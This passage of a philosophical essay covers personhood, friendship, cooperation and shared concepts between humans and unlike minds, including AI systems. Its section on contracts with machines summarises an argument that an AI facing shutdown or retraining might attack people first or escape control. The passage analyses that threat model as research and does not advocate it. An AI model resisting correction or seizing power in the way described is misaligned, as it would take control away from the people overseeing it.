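Nothing on this list mentions a body, but bodies still affect which claims a being can make. A being without feet could never complain that someone had stepped on its foot, so it would have to learn why people object to this. People might also have to learn why it objects to something that would never trouble them.

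Darwall allows that a rational agent could lack these abilities and act only on how good or bad the results would be. It would get off the woman's foot on learning that she was in pain, but it would step back on if that did slightly more good elsewhere, and it wouldn't see that she had any complaint. Darwall thinks it would be missing something. A reviewer of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why we shouldn't just call it a different kind of agent, just as a red oak isn't defective because it can't walk or feel. Some followers of Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, who argues that certain values bind every agent, would doubt that such an agent is possible. If it is possible, then answering to others isn't an invariant of agents in general, though a mutual relationship may still require it.

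### Conditions for an AI person

Francis Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agency | Adapting robustly, in many environments, to achieve coherent goals |
| Theory of mind | Having beliefs about others' beliefs, and using this ability to communicate in language |
| Self-awareness | Knowing facts about itself, knowing that they apply to it, learning about itself by introspection, and being able to reflect on its goals and change them |

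An agent needs much of this to answer for its actions. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed that some shopper was leaving a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor, and then realised that the torn bag was in his own trolley. Until then, he could have agreed that the shopper responsible should clean up without realising that he was that shopper. Similarly, an AI system might know that systems of a certain type must send their users regular reports, but not know that it is a system of that type. An agent's ability to change its own goals also matters, because according to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that others could properly resent the attitude he showed, and disowns that attitude for the future.

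Ward's three conditions don't include a body, and he leaves open whether a person must have one and whether a virtual body would be enough. He suggests bodies may matter because an animal that moves and senses the results learns where it ends and the world begins. If that is right, a system with some other way of acting and observing the effects might learn the same thing.

Ward says his conditions may not be sufficient for personhood. They don't seem sufficient for answerability either, because they don't guarantee that an agent will treat anyone's claims as reasons. Ward points out that theory of mind is as useful for deceiving people as for cooperating with them. A machine could pursue its goals, understand its victims and reflect on its own aims, while regarding every complaint as another fact about the person complaining.

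In early 2025 he surveyed the evidence on language models and found it mixed. Some models could predict their own behaviour or describe habits they had acquired in training, but he knew of no test of whether a system could reflect on its goals and change them. He also points out that if a model makes a promise and engineers then run a thousand copies of it and retrain one, it is unclear which of them should keep the promise. Companies outlast their staff and still have to honour their contracts, because the law defines what counts as the same company. People could adopt a similar rule for AI systems, but it would only settle which system to hold responsible, without giving that system the ability to hold itself responsible.

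### Can a machine be a friend?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that it would be absurd to wish a bottle of wine well, except by hoping that it keeps so that one can drink it. Friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. He adds that they need some degree of equality, which is why people can't be friends with gods, and that they must spend time together and share a life. This describes the best kind of friendship, but he also recognises lesser kinds based on usefulness or pleasure.

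The philosopher John Danaher argued in a 2017 post published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that robots might one day qualify even for the best kind of friendship, which he takes to require shared values, honesty, equality and a variety of activities together. He argues first that future robots may develop inner lives and really meet these conditions. His second argument is that a robot's behaving as if it met them would be enough. We can judge a human friend's mind only by the friend's behaviour, he says, so if a robot behaved just as well, we would have no good reason to treat it differently. He developed the case in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

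We find out about friendship through behaviour, but the argument from performance doesn't show that friendship consists of behaviour. Suppose a man courts a rich widow for thirty years, and after his death she finds a diary that shows he despised her all along. She will conclude that he was never her friend, even though his behaviour had been good evidence that he was. Danaher himself says that discovering lies is much worse in a deep friendship than in one based on tennis, and the natural explanation is that the friend's real attitude was part of what mattered.

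Danaher also asks why it would be worse for a robot to serve its manufacturer at its owner's expense than for a human friend to betray someone. On the fourth view, the difference is that the friend can answer to the person he betrayed. If he passes on a secret, he has to face that person, and may apologise or lose the friendship. If a robot passes on a secret because its maker designed it to, the owner has a complaint against the maker but may have nobody to forgive.

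Machines can more easily meet the condition of equality if it means an equal standing to make claims. A chess champion and a beginner can be friends, so a robot's skill at calculation is no obstacle. A greater obstacle is that manufacturers have reasons to build companions that never refuse, complain or leave. Such a companion makes no claims on its owner, so it can't see the owner as having let it down.

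In her 2025 doctoral thesis, Hornsby argues that current robots can't love people back or recognise them as friends, and calls what people have with them quasi-friendship. She considers users who believe the robot is their friend deluded, while those who knowingly make believe are playing a game. Alexis Elder (2016) is particularly concerned about patients who can't tell the difference, and wants designers to avoid "manufacturing false friends". She prefers Paro, a robot seal, to a realistic robot baby, because people rarely meet seals and are less likely to mistake Paro for a real seal.

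These objections don't refute Danaher's more modest claim that people can have useful or pleasant relations with robots that give nothing back, as long as they don't confuse these with the best kind of friendship. He gives the example of soldiers in Iraq who held a military funeral, with a 21-gun salute, for a bomb-disposal robot they called Boomer. The soldiers might have known that Boomer had never cared about them. Danaher also suggests that a robot could improve friendships between people. For example, someone who has a robot to help with dressing and washing no longer has to ask a friend, and may find it easier to meet that friend as an equal.

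Levin warns against two opposite mistakes. He uses "objectophelia" for attachment to things that seem to have minds but lack the agency to return a deep relationship. He thinks it is even worse to love only one's own kind, because that has led to so much cruelty in the past. Aristotle's view of slavery shows how the two warnings can conflict. He said that a master can't be friends with a slave as a slave, since a slave is a living tool, but can be friends with him as a human being. Requiring friends to be equals protects people from false friends, but it can also make an imposed inequality look like a fact about the people it was imposed on.

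### Babies, dogs and being owed something

A three-month-old baby can't make a claim or answer for ignoring one, yet people love her and owe her a great deal. Strawson says that parents have to combine the objective attitude with the reactive ones, and that the balance shifts as the child grows. They scold a toddler who only half understands blame, and this rehearsal gradually turns into real blame. But a dog will never be able to answer for itself, and neither will some people with severe intellectual disabilities. If people owe them anything, it can't be because they will someday be able to answer for themselves.

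In a 2018 article, Darwall explains that an agent must have the abilities he describes before others can hold it to account, and that having them is enough to give it the authority to make claims. But he doesn't say that it needs them to have that authority, so a baby might have claims that others must make for her. If a man leaves a baby in a hot car, a passer-by can demand that he open the door. The man has to explain himself to the passer-by, but the baby is the one he has wronged. David Hume would grant less to creatures too weak to resist us, since he thought we owe them kindness but not justice.

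Being owed something is therefore different from being a party to a mutual relationship. People need only be able to harm or benefit a dog to owe it decent treatment. To be a party, the dog would also have to hold itself to claims. Dogs do sometimes seem to protest. Friederike Range and co-workers found in 2009 that dogs were quicker to stop giving a paw when a dog beside them got food for it and they didn't. This may be a rudimentary complaint, but the experiment didn't test whether a dog would accept a complaint against itself.

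The opposite case, an agent that can answer for what it does but has no feelings to hurt, is harder to imagine. On Darwall's account, being able to answer is enough to give an agent the authority to make claims, so people would owe this agent something, perhaps to keep their promises to it. A follower of Jonas could reply that breaking a promise to a being with nothing at stake wrongs nobody. The disagreement depends partly on whether holding oneself responsible requires the ability to feel guilty. If it does, such an agent is impossible, but if it only requires judging and correcting one's own conduct, a machine might do it.

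Parents and babies also have a two-way relationship long before either can hold the other to account. In a 1978 study, Edward Tronick and his colleagues asked mothers to stop playing with their babies and hold their faces still. The babies smiled and gestured to win them back, then turned away when it didn't work. Each side had been responding to the other, and the baby noticed when the mother stopped. The fourth view therefore best describes relationships in which people can make promises, blame each other and forgive, but it is too narrow to account for love or attachment.

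### Relations before properties

All these arguments start from what a being can do or feel and use that to settle how to treat it. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), argue for the reverse order, because people already relate to other beings before they know what those beings are like, and work out their properties afterwards. Levin comes close to this view when he says that words such as "mind" and "robot" are best understood as ways for systems to relate to each other, not as objective descriptions.

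Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue for the change because people disagree about which property gives a being moral standing, and nobody can look into another mind to check for it. They add that past lists of qualifications tended to leave out women, foreigners and animals. Gunkel also draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a demand on us before we know anything else about them.

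Relations affect what people notice. A family that names a pig and lets it sleep in the kitchen will discover moods and preferences that it never noticed in the pigs it raised for meat. But the pigs in the barn can feel fear too, so the pig in the kitchen didn't get that capacity from its relation with the family. Living with the pig taught the family about pigs, which is a reason to spend time with unfamiliar beings before judging them. It doesn't show that the relation gives the pig its standing.

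If relations settled moral standing, appearances would decide too much. A company could give a vacuum cleaner large eyes and a sad voice, and people might then protect it better than a fish, which can't cry out. A hermit with no friends would have little standing. It would also be hard to say what was wrong with a society that related to some people as property. Gunkel could answer that Levinas doesn't let us choose whose demands count, and that people who base standing on a being's own properties also rely on how others appear to them.

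The fourth view can help the relational approach with the case of slavery. Enslaved people argued, petitioned and went to court for their freedom, so their relation to their owners already included claims that the owners refused to answer. Someone who starts from relations can therefore say that the owners ignored half of the relation. This argument works only for beings that can speak up for themselves. A fish can't object to a net, so someone has to study the fish to find out whether the net hurts it.

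## Fifth view: compatible interests are enough

People in parts of Africa have long worked with greater honeyguides, although these wild birds can't be held accountable for wasting someone's time. A honeyguide often knows where bees are nesting but can't easily get past them. A honey-hunter can subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, but has trouble finding it. So the bird chatters to him and flies ahead towards the nest. He takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax he leaves.

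Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists think that very different agents can live alongside each other as long as each gains from dealing with the other and can check what it is getting. The agents don't need the same values or the same kind of body. Much of the work behind this view comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### What the hunter's call does

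Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique attract honeyguides with a trill and a grunt, "brrr-hm". Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call or to any sign of people. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode walked with two hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a portable speaker played a recording every seven seconds. Some searches used the hunters' call, and others used Yao words or animal sounds of similar loudness. With the call, the chance that a bird would guide the party rose from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest that way rose from 17% to 54%.

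The birds therefore respond to the call itself. We learn less from the experiment about what the call means to them. Spottiswoode interprets it as a statement that the hunter is looking for bees' nests, but a bird that had learned only that this sound often leads to wax would behave in the same way. The hunters don't have to settle what the bird believes, as an interpreter following Davidson would. They only need to see whether there is a nest in the tree.

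Hunters and birds want different things. The honeyguide wants wax and the Yao hunter wants honey. In Eswatini, most of the bird's partners are boys herding cattle who hunt for fun, according to *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025).

Their interests can also conflict. Yao hunters leave wax for the bird after a harvest because they believe that a cheated bird will find them fewer nests or lead them to a dangerous animal. Honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, though *To Bees or Not to Bees* concludes that this is probably not punishment. Hunters elsewhere deliberately reduce the bird's share. The anthropologist Brian Wood told NPR (2016) that the relationship has elements of both mutualism and manipulation.

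Honeyguides are only a moderately difficult test of this view, because birds and people inherited hearing and good daytime vision from the same distant ancestors. The bird can hear the hunter shout, and the hunter can see where the bird flies. The partnership shows how little two animals need to have in common beyond their senses, but it doesn't show that they could cooperate without shared senses.

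### How a signal gets its meaning

The sound of the call is arbitrary. The Hadza of Tanzania whistle to their honeyguides. In a study published in 2023, Spottiswoode and Wood played each people's call in both countries, and the birds cooperated much more readily with the local one. Somehow each population of birds and people has settled on a signal without anyone being able to propose it.

The philosopher David Lewis described how this is possible in *Convention* (1969). In his version of the Paul Revere story, a sexton in Boston can see whether British soldiers are coming by land or by sea. Revere can't, but he has to warn people which to prepare for. The sexton can hang one lantern or two in the church tower. Both men want the warning to match the route. If they both use one lantern for land and two for sea, they succeed every time, and the opposite code works just as well. Once they both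 use either code, neither man can do better by switching on his own.

Lewis's pair could agree on the code beforehand, but later work showed that agents can also arrive at one by trial and error. Suppose the sexton has one urn for land and another for sea, each containing a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each signal, each containing a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". Each man draws a ball from the urn that matches what he sees, follows its label and puts it back. If the warning was right, he also adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

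At first they succeed half the time. Suppose the soldiers come by sea, and by chance the sexton hangs two lanterns and Revere prepares for the sea. The next time soldiers come by sea, the sexton hangs two lanterns with probability 2/3, and if he does, Revere prepares for the sea with probability 2/3. If the sexton hangs one lantern, Revere still has an even chance of being right. Their chance of success that time is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or about 0.61. Each success makes the same combination more likely. In 2009 mathematicians proved that when the two routes are equally likely, this process always leads to a perfect code in the long run. With three or more situations to signal, some simulated pairs get stuck using one signal for two of them.

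Neither player needs a language or a theory of the other's mind, so a bird or a simple program could play either part. But both must be able to detect the signal, and the same outcomes must reward both. If Revere had been a British spy who gained from wrong warnings, the urns would never have settled into a code.

### How much common interest does talk require?

Most pairs of agents have interests that only partly agree. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much one such agent can tell the other when sending a message does not itself make either of them better or worse off.

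Suppose a forest warden knows today's fire risk, t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A fire chief chooses how many crews to send out, y, on the same scale. She wants y to equal t, while the warden is more cautious and wants it to equal t + b, where b is his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between y and the value they wanted, so hers is (y − t)² and his is (y − t − b)².

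If she believed exact figures, he would add b to every one of them, and she would soon stop believing him. A vague report can still be credible. Suppose that he only says "low", "medium" or "high", and that she responds to each word by choosing the middle of its range. When the risk is exactly on the boundary between two words, he must have no preference between them, or he would move the boundary. The number of crews he wants there, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore be halfway between the two middles. This makes each range 4b longer than the one below it.

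With N words, these extra lengths add up to 4b × (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. The warden can use N words only if this total is less than 1, because the extra lengths must fit between 0 and 1 and leave some room for the first range.

If b is 0.05, three words take up 0.6 and four would take up 1.2, so three is the limit. The remaining 0.4, shared among the three ranges, gives lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. "Low" then covers risks up to about 0.133, "medium" covers those from there to 0.467, and "high" covers the rest. The chief's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she knew nothing about the day's risk.

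If b is 0.25, even with only two words, the range for the second would fill the whole scale and leave no room for the first. She can then learn nothing about the risk from what the warden says. Yet the two still agree about a good deal, since both want more crews when the risk is 0.9 than when it is 0.1, and she would be glad to know which kind of day it is. But if she acted on the word "high", he would also say it on many days when she would want him to say "low".

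Free talk can therefore be informative only if the speaker and listener have some interest in common. A common interest doesn't guarantee that it will be, because if the chief ignores every report, the warden has no reason to take care over them, and this can continue indefinitely. The principle of charity leaves out the need for a common interest. An interpreter may know exactly what an enemy's sentence means and still have no reason to believe it.

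Two features of the model limit what we can conclude about unfamiliar beings. The first is that the warden faces no penalty for exaggerating and the chief can't check his reports. If she could visit the forest, or fine him for exaggerating, he could tell her much more. The second is that she knows the size of his bias. A listener dealing with a being whose wants are unknown would have to find that out first.

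### Getting help without a common language

The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked in 2008 whether one machine could get help from another when the two had no common language. They developed a fuller theory with Oded Goldreich in 2012. Their approach, goal-oriented communication, starts from the goal of the first machine, the user. The second machine, the server, counts as helpful if at least one way of dealing with it would achieve that goal, though the user doesn't know which.

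The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) describes the two other parts of the theory. One is a referee, possibly hypothetical, who judges whether the user has reached its goal. The other is sensing, the user's ability to work out the referee's verdict for itself.

Suppose a user wants to know which two numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to give 8,051. It can't find them, but the server can, and replies in a code the user doesn't know. The user tries one decoding rule after another, multiplying the two numbers each rule gives, until a rule gives 83 and 97. Their product is 8,051, so the user has its answer, whether or not the server's symbols meant 83 and 97.

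According to the theorem, if the user can reliably sense its progress, a single strategy will reach the goal with every helpful server, whatever language the server uses. The user goes through all possible programs for dealing with a server, shortest first, and drops each one when sensing indicates failure. Reliable sensing must never keep indicating success while the user is failing. With every helpful server, at least one program must also lead to an indication of success, or the user would search forever. The goal must also remain achievable after failed attempts, so the strategy would not work for learning to defuse a bomb.

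The search can be extremely slow. Each extra bit, or binary digit, doubles the number of possible programs. If a server helps only users who first send it a particular string of 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion strings to try, and a user trying a thousand every second could need 35 years. The server meets the definition of helpful, but few users could wait that long. Anything the two sides share, such as a number system or a habit of answering questions in order, shortens the search. In this theory, a common language therefore saves time but is not required for communication.

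Sensing is the part the user can't do without, and it is weak in many relationships. A sick traveller who gets medicine from a being she can't talk to will notice if her fever goes down, but not if the medicine will damage her liver in ten years. An agent can also learn to pass the other's test without providing what the test is meant to detect. Honeyguides, which Scientific American compares to cuckoos, do this to other birds. They lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts feed the chick as if it were their own. The hunter has a much better test, because he can taste the honey.

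### Why keep a bargain?

Even when both sides can check what they have received, one of them may do better by cheating. The Greek historian Herodotus reported that Carthaginian traders sailed to a coast in Africa, laid out their goods on the beach, returned to their ships and sent up smoke. The local people came down, put gold beside the goods and withdrew. The traders then came ashore to look, and if they thought the gold too little, they went back to their ships and waited for more. Herodotus says neither side touched what the other had left until both were satisfied. Historians doubt parts of the story, but it raises the question of why nobody simply took everything.

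The prisoner's dilemma is a game that models the temptation to cheat. If both players are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gains 0. A player gains more by cheating whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both cheat, even though each would gain more if both were honest.

Repeated meetings can make honesty the better choice. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next meeting compared with this one. A δ of 0.9 could mean that the player is slightly impatient, or that there is a 10% chance the two never meet again. Suppose each side stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats at every later meeting. Honesty is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 at each later meeting, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

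| Weight of the next meeting (δ) | Always honest | Cheat now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

Each side has to recognise the other when they meet again and notice when it has been cheated, but it doesn't have to like the other or know what it is made of. Recognising an agent could be difficult if it can change its appearance or send a copy of itself. The meetings must also have no known end. If both sides knew which meeting was the last, they would cheat at that one, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating at the one before, and so on back to the first.

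As with the warden and the chief, a good outcome is possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to cheat every time, neither gains by being honest alone, however large δ is. So the Carthaginians needed some reason to think the other side might be honest before they left the first bale on the beach.

### Creatures too weak to make resentment felt

The threat in this game is that a cheated player can make the cheat worse off later. In *Of Justice*, David Hume imagines a species living among us that can't do this, because it is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. He says we would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but justice wouldn't restrain us. They couldn't own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Our dealings with them wouldn't count as society, which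 in his view requires some degree of equality.

Hume thinks that justice exists because it is useful to the people who keep to it. He argues for this by imagining situations in which it would be useless. If nature supplied everybody with more than they could want, nobody would bother to say what belonged to whom. If people were starving after a shipwreck, they would seize any food they could reach. Rules of property are useful between these extremes, where goods are limited and people can gain by respecting each other's share.

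In the repeated game, power changes this by degrees. Suppose the weaker side can't fully punish cheating, so the stronger side gets x instead of 1 at each meeting after it cheats. Honesty is then in the stronger side's interest only if δ is at least 2/(5 − x). This threshold is 0.5 when x is 1, as before, and 0.67 when x is 2. When x reaches 3, the stronger side does as well by taking as by trading and the threshold reaches 1, so even a very patient player has no selfish reason to be fair.

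Hume's own examples should make anyone cautious about applying the passage, because the stronger side usually decides whether the other is too weak to matter, and it benefits from deciding that it is. He says the passage plainly describes our situation with regard to animals. He then says that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Hume shares the prejudices of his time in calling those peoples barbarous, but he treats the comparison as a temptation rather than a correct judgment.

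Hume also describes how justice can spread. Rules begin within a family, extend to a society of several families, and reach other societies once people see the advantages of dealing with them. The rules could extend to an unfamiliar being in the same way, without it first having to prove that it has feelings. But if people acted only from self-interest, the rules would not protect a being with nothing to offer, or an orphaned baby among strangers. Hume thinks people have other motives too, which is why he adds the duty of gentleness.

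### Contracts with machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose that some future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They note that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which aren't human either. Their argument is about protecting people and doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

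The argument concerns systems that pursue goals people don't share, can predict what others will do, and are powerful enough that they might escape human control but couldn't be sure of winning a fight. Under present law, such a system would be its maker's property, and the maker would want to shut it down or retrain it. Either would stop it from achieving its goal, so it would have a reason to attack first. People could foresee this, which would give them a reason to attack before it did.

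They give this conflict the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening to punish the system wouldn't help, since it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein find that giving the system a right not to be deleted would create only a fragile peace. Suppose that people keep the system running but make it work for them, and that this gives them 3,500 and the system 1,500. The system prefers this to a war that would bring it 1,000, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people couldn't give up the 1,000 that the system needs and still keep 3,000 for themselves. And because every concession leaves people with less, the system has reason to doubt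 that they will keep their word.

Trade creates something new to share. A system that needs computer time could design a vaccine in exchange for it, and a court could make either side keep the bargain. A court couldn't enforce a single treaty not to attack, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking, and they can gain more by continuing to trade. This works only if neither side knows which exchange will be the last, for the same reason as in the repeated game.

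Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight that players give to the future, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if a side discounts the future heavily enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange gets δ times the weight of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At one exchange a day, a side would have to give next year at least 80% of the weight of this year. Many people and companies do, but a government that expected a rival to seize the system within months would not.

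They acknowledge that trade doesn't remove the danger completely. When trade is possible, attacking is no longer always the best choice, but it is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. They see the law as a way for each side to show the other that it intends to trade.

They cite research on people as evidence that commerce prevents violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have had less religious violence. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. All of this research concerns groups who share a human body and most human needs, and who could usually hurt each other. It supports the general idea but can't show how far the idea extends to other kinds of agent.

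One objection is that a system with property could buy computers, weapons or influence and become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that the risk of war depends on whether a side expects to gain more from war than from peace. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect to get 40% from war, so both would do better to divide everything without fighting. Salib and Goldstein would also make the system's rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and would deny it any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private.

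But the same calculation shows that compatible interests can prevent war without making the peace fair, because the terms depend on strength. If the system had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth 72% of the total to it and 8% to people. Peace would still be better for both, but people could expect no more than 28% and might get little more than 8%.

The argument also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take twice as long but charges $300 for the job, so she hires him, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its machines if doing the job itself would use computer chips it needed for something more valuable.

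This works only if hiring people doesn't use up whatever the system is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the scarce resource, a system that could do the work with less of it would have no reason to employ them. Something like this happened to working horses. Americans kept more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could pull as well as ever, but they had to be fed every day, and tractors and trucks did the work more cheaply.

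Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had nothing left to offer, private law rights would no longer protect them, and the system would do best by taking what they owned. Trading land or minerals would only delay this until people had none left to trade. They would then be in the position of Hume's weak creatures, and their safety would depend on whether the system's values gave it any reason to be gentle.

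## Do very different minds form the same concepts?

A machine that needs help from a helper whose code it doesn't know gets that help sooner if the two share something, such as a number system. Even very different agents might share much more than that if they learn the same concepts from the world. Anything that moves around on Earth benefits from telling solid objects from gaps, whether by sight, echo or touch. People could translate between their own thoughts and those of a being with a very different body if the structure of the world leads every good learner to similar concepts, but many translations will fail if concepts depend mostly on bodies and senses.

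Davidson argued that to interpret a speaker, we have to assume that the speaker shares most of our beliefs. But needing to assume this doesn't give us a reason to expect that a very different being will share them. We would have a reason if different learners tended to form the same concepts.

### Measuring likeness

Most tests so far use artificial neural networks, because researchers can read their internal states. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something. In a neural network, it is the list of numbers the network produces for an input, such as a photograph. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs produce similar lists in each. They can't compare the two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other.

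Suppose a vision model processes six photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each item, the table lists the two other items that each model places closest to it, closest first.

| Item | Closest photographs | Closest captions |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | fruit bat, mouse | mouse, fruit bat |
| Fruit bat | crow, mouse | mouse, crow |
| Mouse | fruit bat, crow | fruit bat, crow |
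| Lemon | tennis ball, mouse | fruit bat, mouse |
| Tennis ball | lemon, racket | racket, lemon |
| Racket | tennis ball, lemon | tennis ball, lemon |

If we count two neighbours for each item, the models agree fully on five items and on one of the lemon's two neighbours, so their score is 5.5/6, or 0.92. If we count just the closest neighbour, they agree only on the mouse and the racket, and the score falls to 2/6, or 0.33. It falls because the models sort the items into roughly the same groups but arrange the items within each group differently.

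Even unrelated models would sometimes agree by chance. With k neighbours and n items, their expected score is k/(n − 1), which here is 0.4 for two neighbours and 0.2 for one.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure to compare vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with ten neighbours for each. The vision models had mostly learned from images alone and the language models from text alone. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

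"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Images and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same things, and a good enough learner could work out from either set what those things are. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations can serve them all. Larger networks are more likely to find a good one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

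They also prove a result about an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Some networks learn to represent two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose butter appears in 10% of scenes, bread in 20%, and both in 8%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 2% of scenes, so they appear together 4 times as often as they would by chance. In the idealised world, descriptions mention butter and bread exactly as often as pictures show them, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the descriptions both learn a similarity of log 4.

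Real writers leave out what readers would expect. Suppose they always mention butter when there is no bread, but only a quarter of the time when there is. Butter then appears in 4% of descriptions, and butter and bread appear together in 2%, compared with the 0.8% expected by chance. The ratio falls to 2.5, so the two networks learn different similarities from the same breakfasts. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They also point out that some information is available through only one kind of input. For example, touch can convey a ball's shape but not its colour, and a photograph can't show that somebody believes in free speech.

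Colour is one of the better examples in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis". The paper arranges colours first by how often they occur close together in photographs, then by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly match the way people perceive colours as similar. The language models had learned about colour only from text written by people who had seen it.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

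Later studies found several problems with the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. This happens partly because longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers get more chances at a high score.

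Gröger and colleagues correct the score by shuffling the captions so that each image has the wrong one, recalculating the best match, and repeating this many times. They count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured agreement with CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured agreement by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are.

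Even this agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that among 1,024 images, two models can pick the same neighbour just because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision model given a photo of a car can find another car at the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million and still counted ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

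*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024. That is right, and Koepke and colleagues found that the score holds steady if the number of neighbours is kept at 1% of the set. But when they enlarged the set in the same way for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, those pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. So a vision model and a language model mostly don't agree on fine detail, though two models of the same kind can.

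Missing information explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer and longer captions, up to 500 words per image. Agreement improved at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares how the models rank all the distances between items, image–text pairs reached only 51–58% of the level for pairs of vision models. Koepke and colleagues use Uexküll's word to describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*.

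The claim that better language models agree more with vision models has held up in some conditions. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia set and found that the trend levels off for recent models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the cause was the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the image. When they used careful descriptions written by people, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with vision models was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia set. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Skill at arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

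Herbst and colleagues also report scores above 0.3 for image–text pairs on two sets with good captions, about twice Huh and colleagues' best score. Models of the same kind score about 0.5. These sets again held 1,024 items, so the higher scores are evidence of shared groups but do not show agreement on fine detail. A person and a being with different senses might therefore easily agree that something is a car but disagree about which other cars it most resembles.

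### Translation without a dictionary

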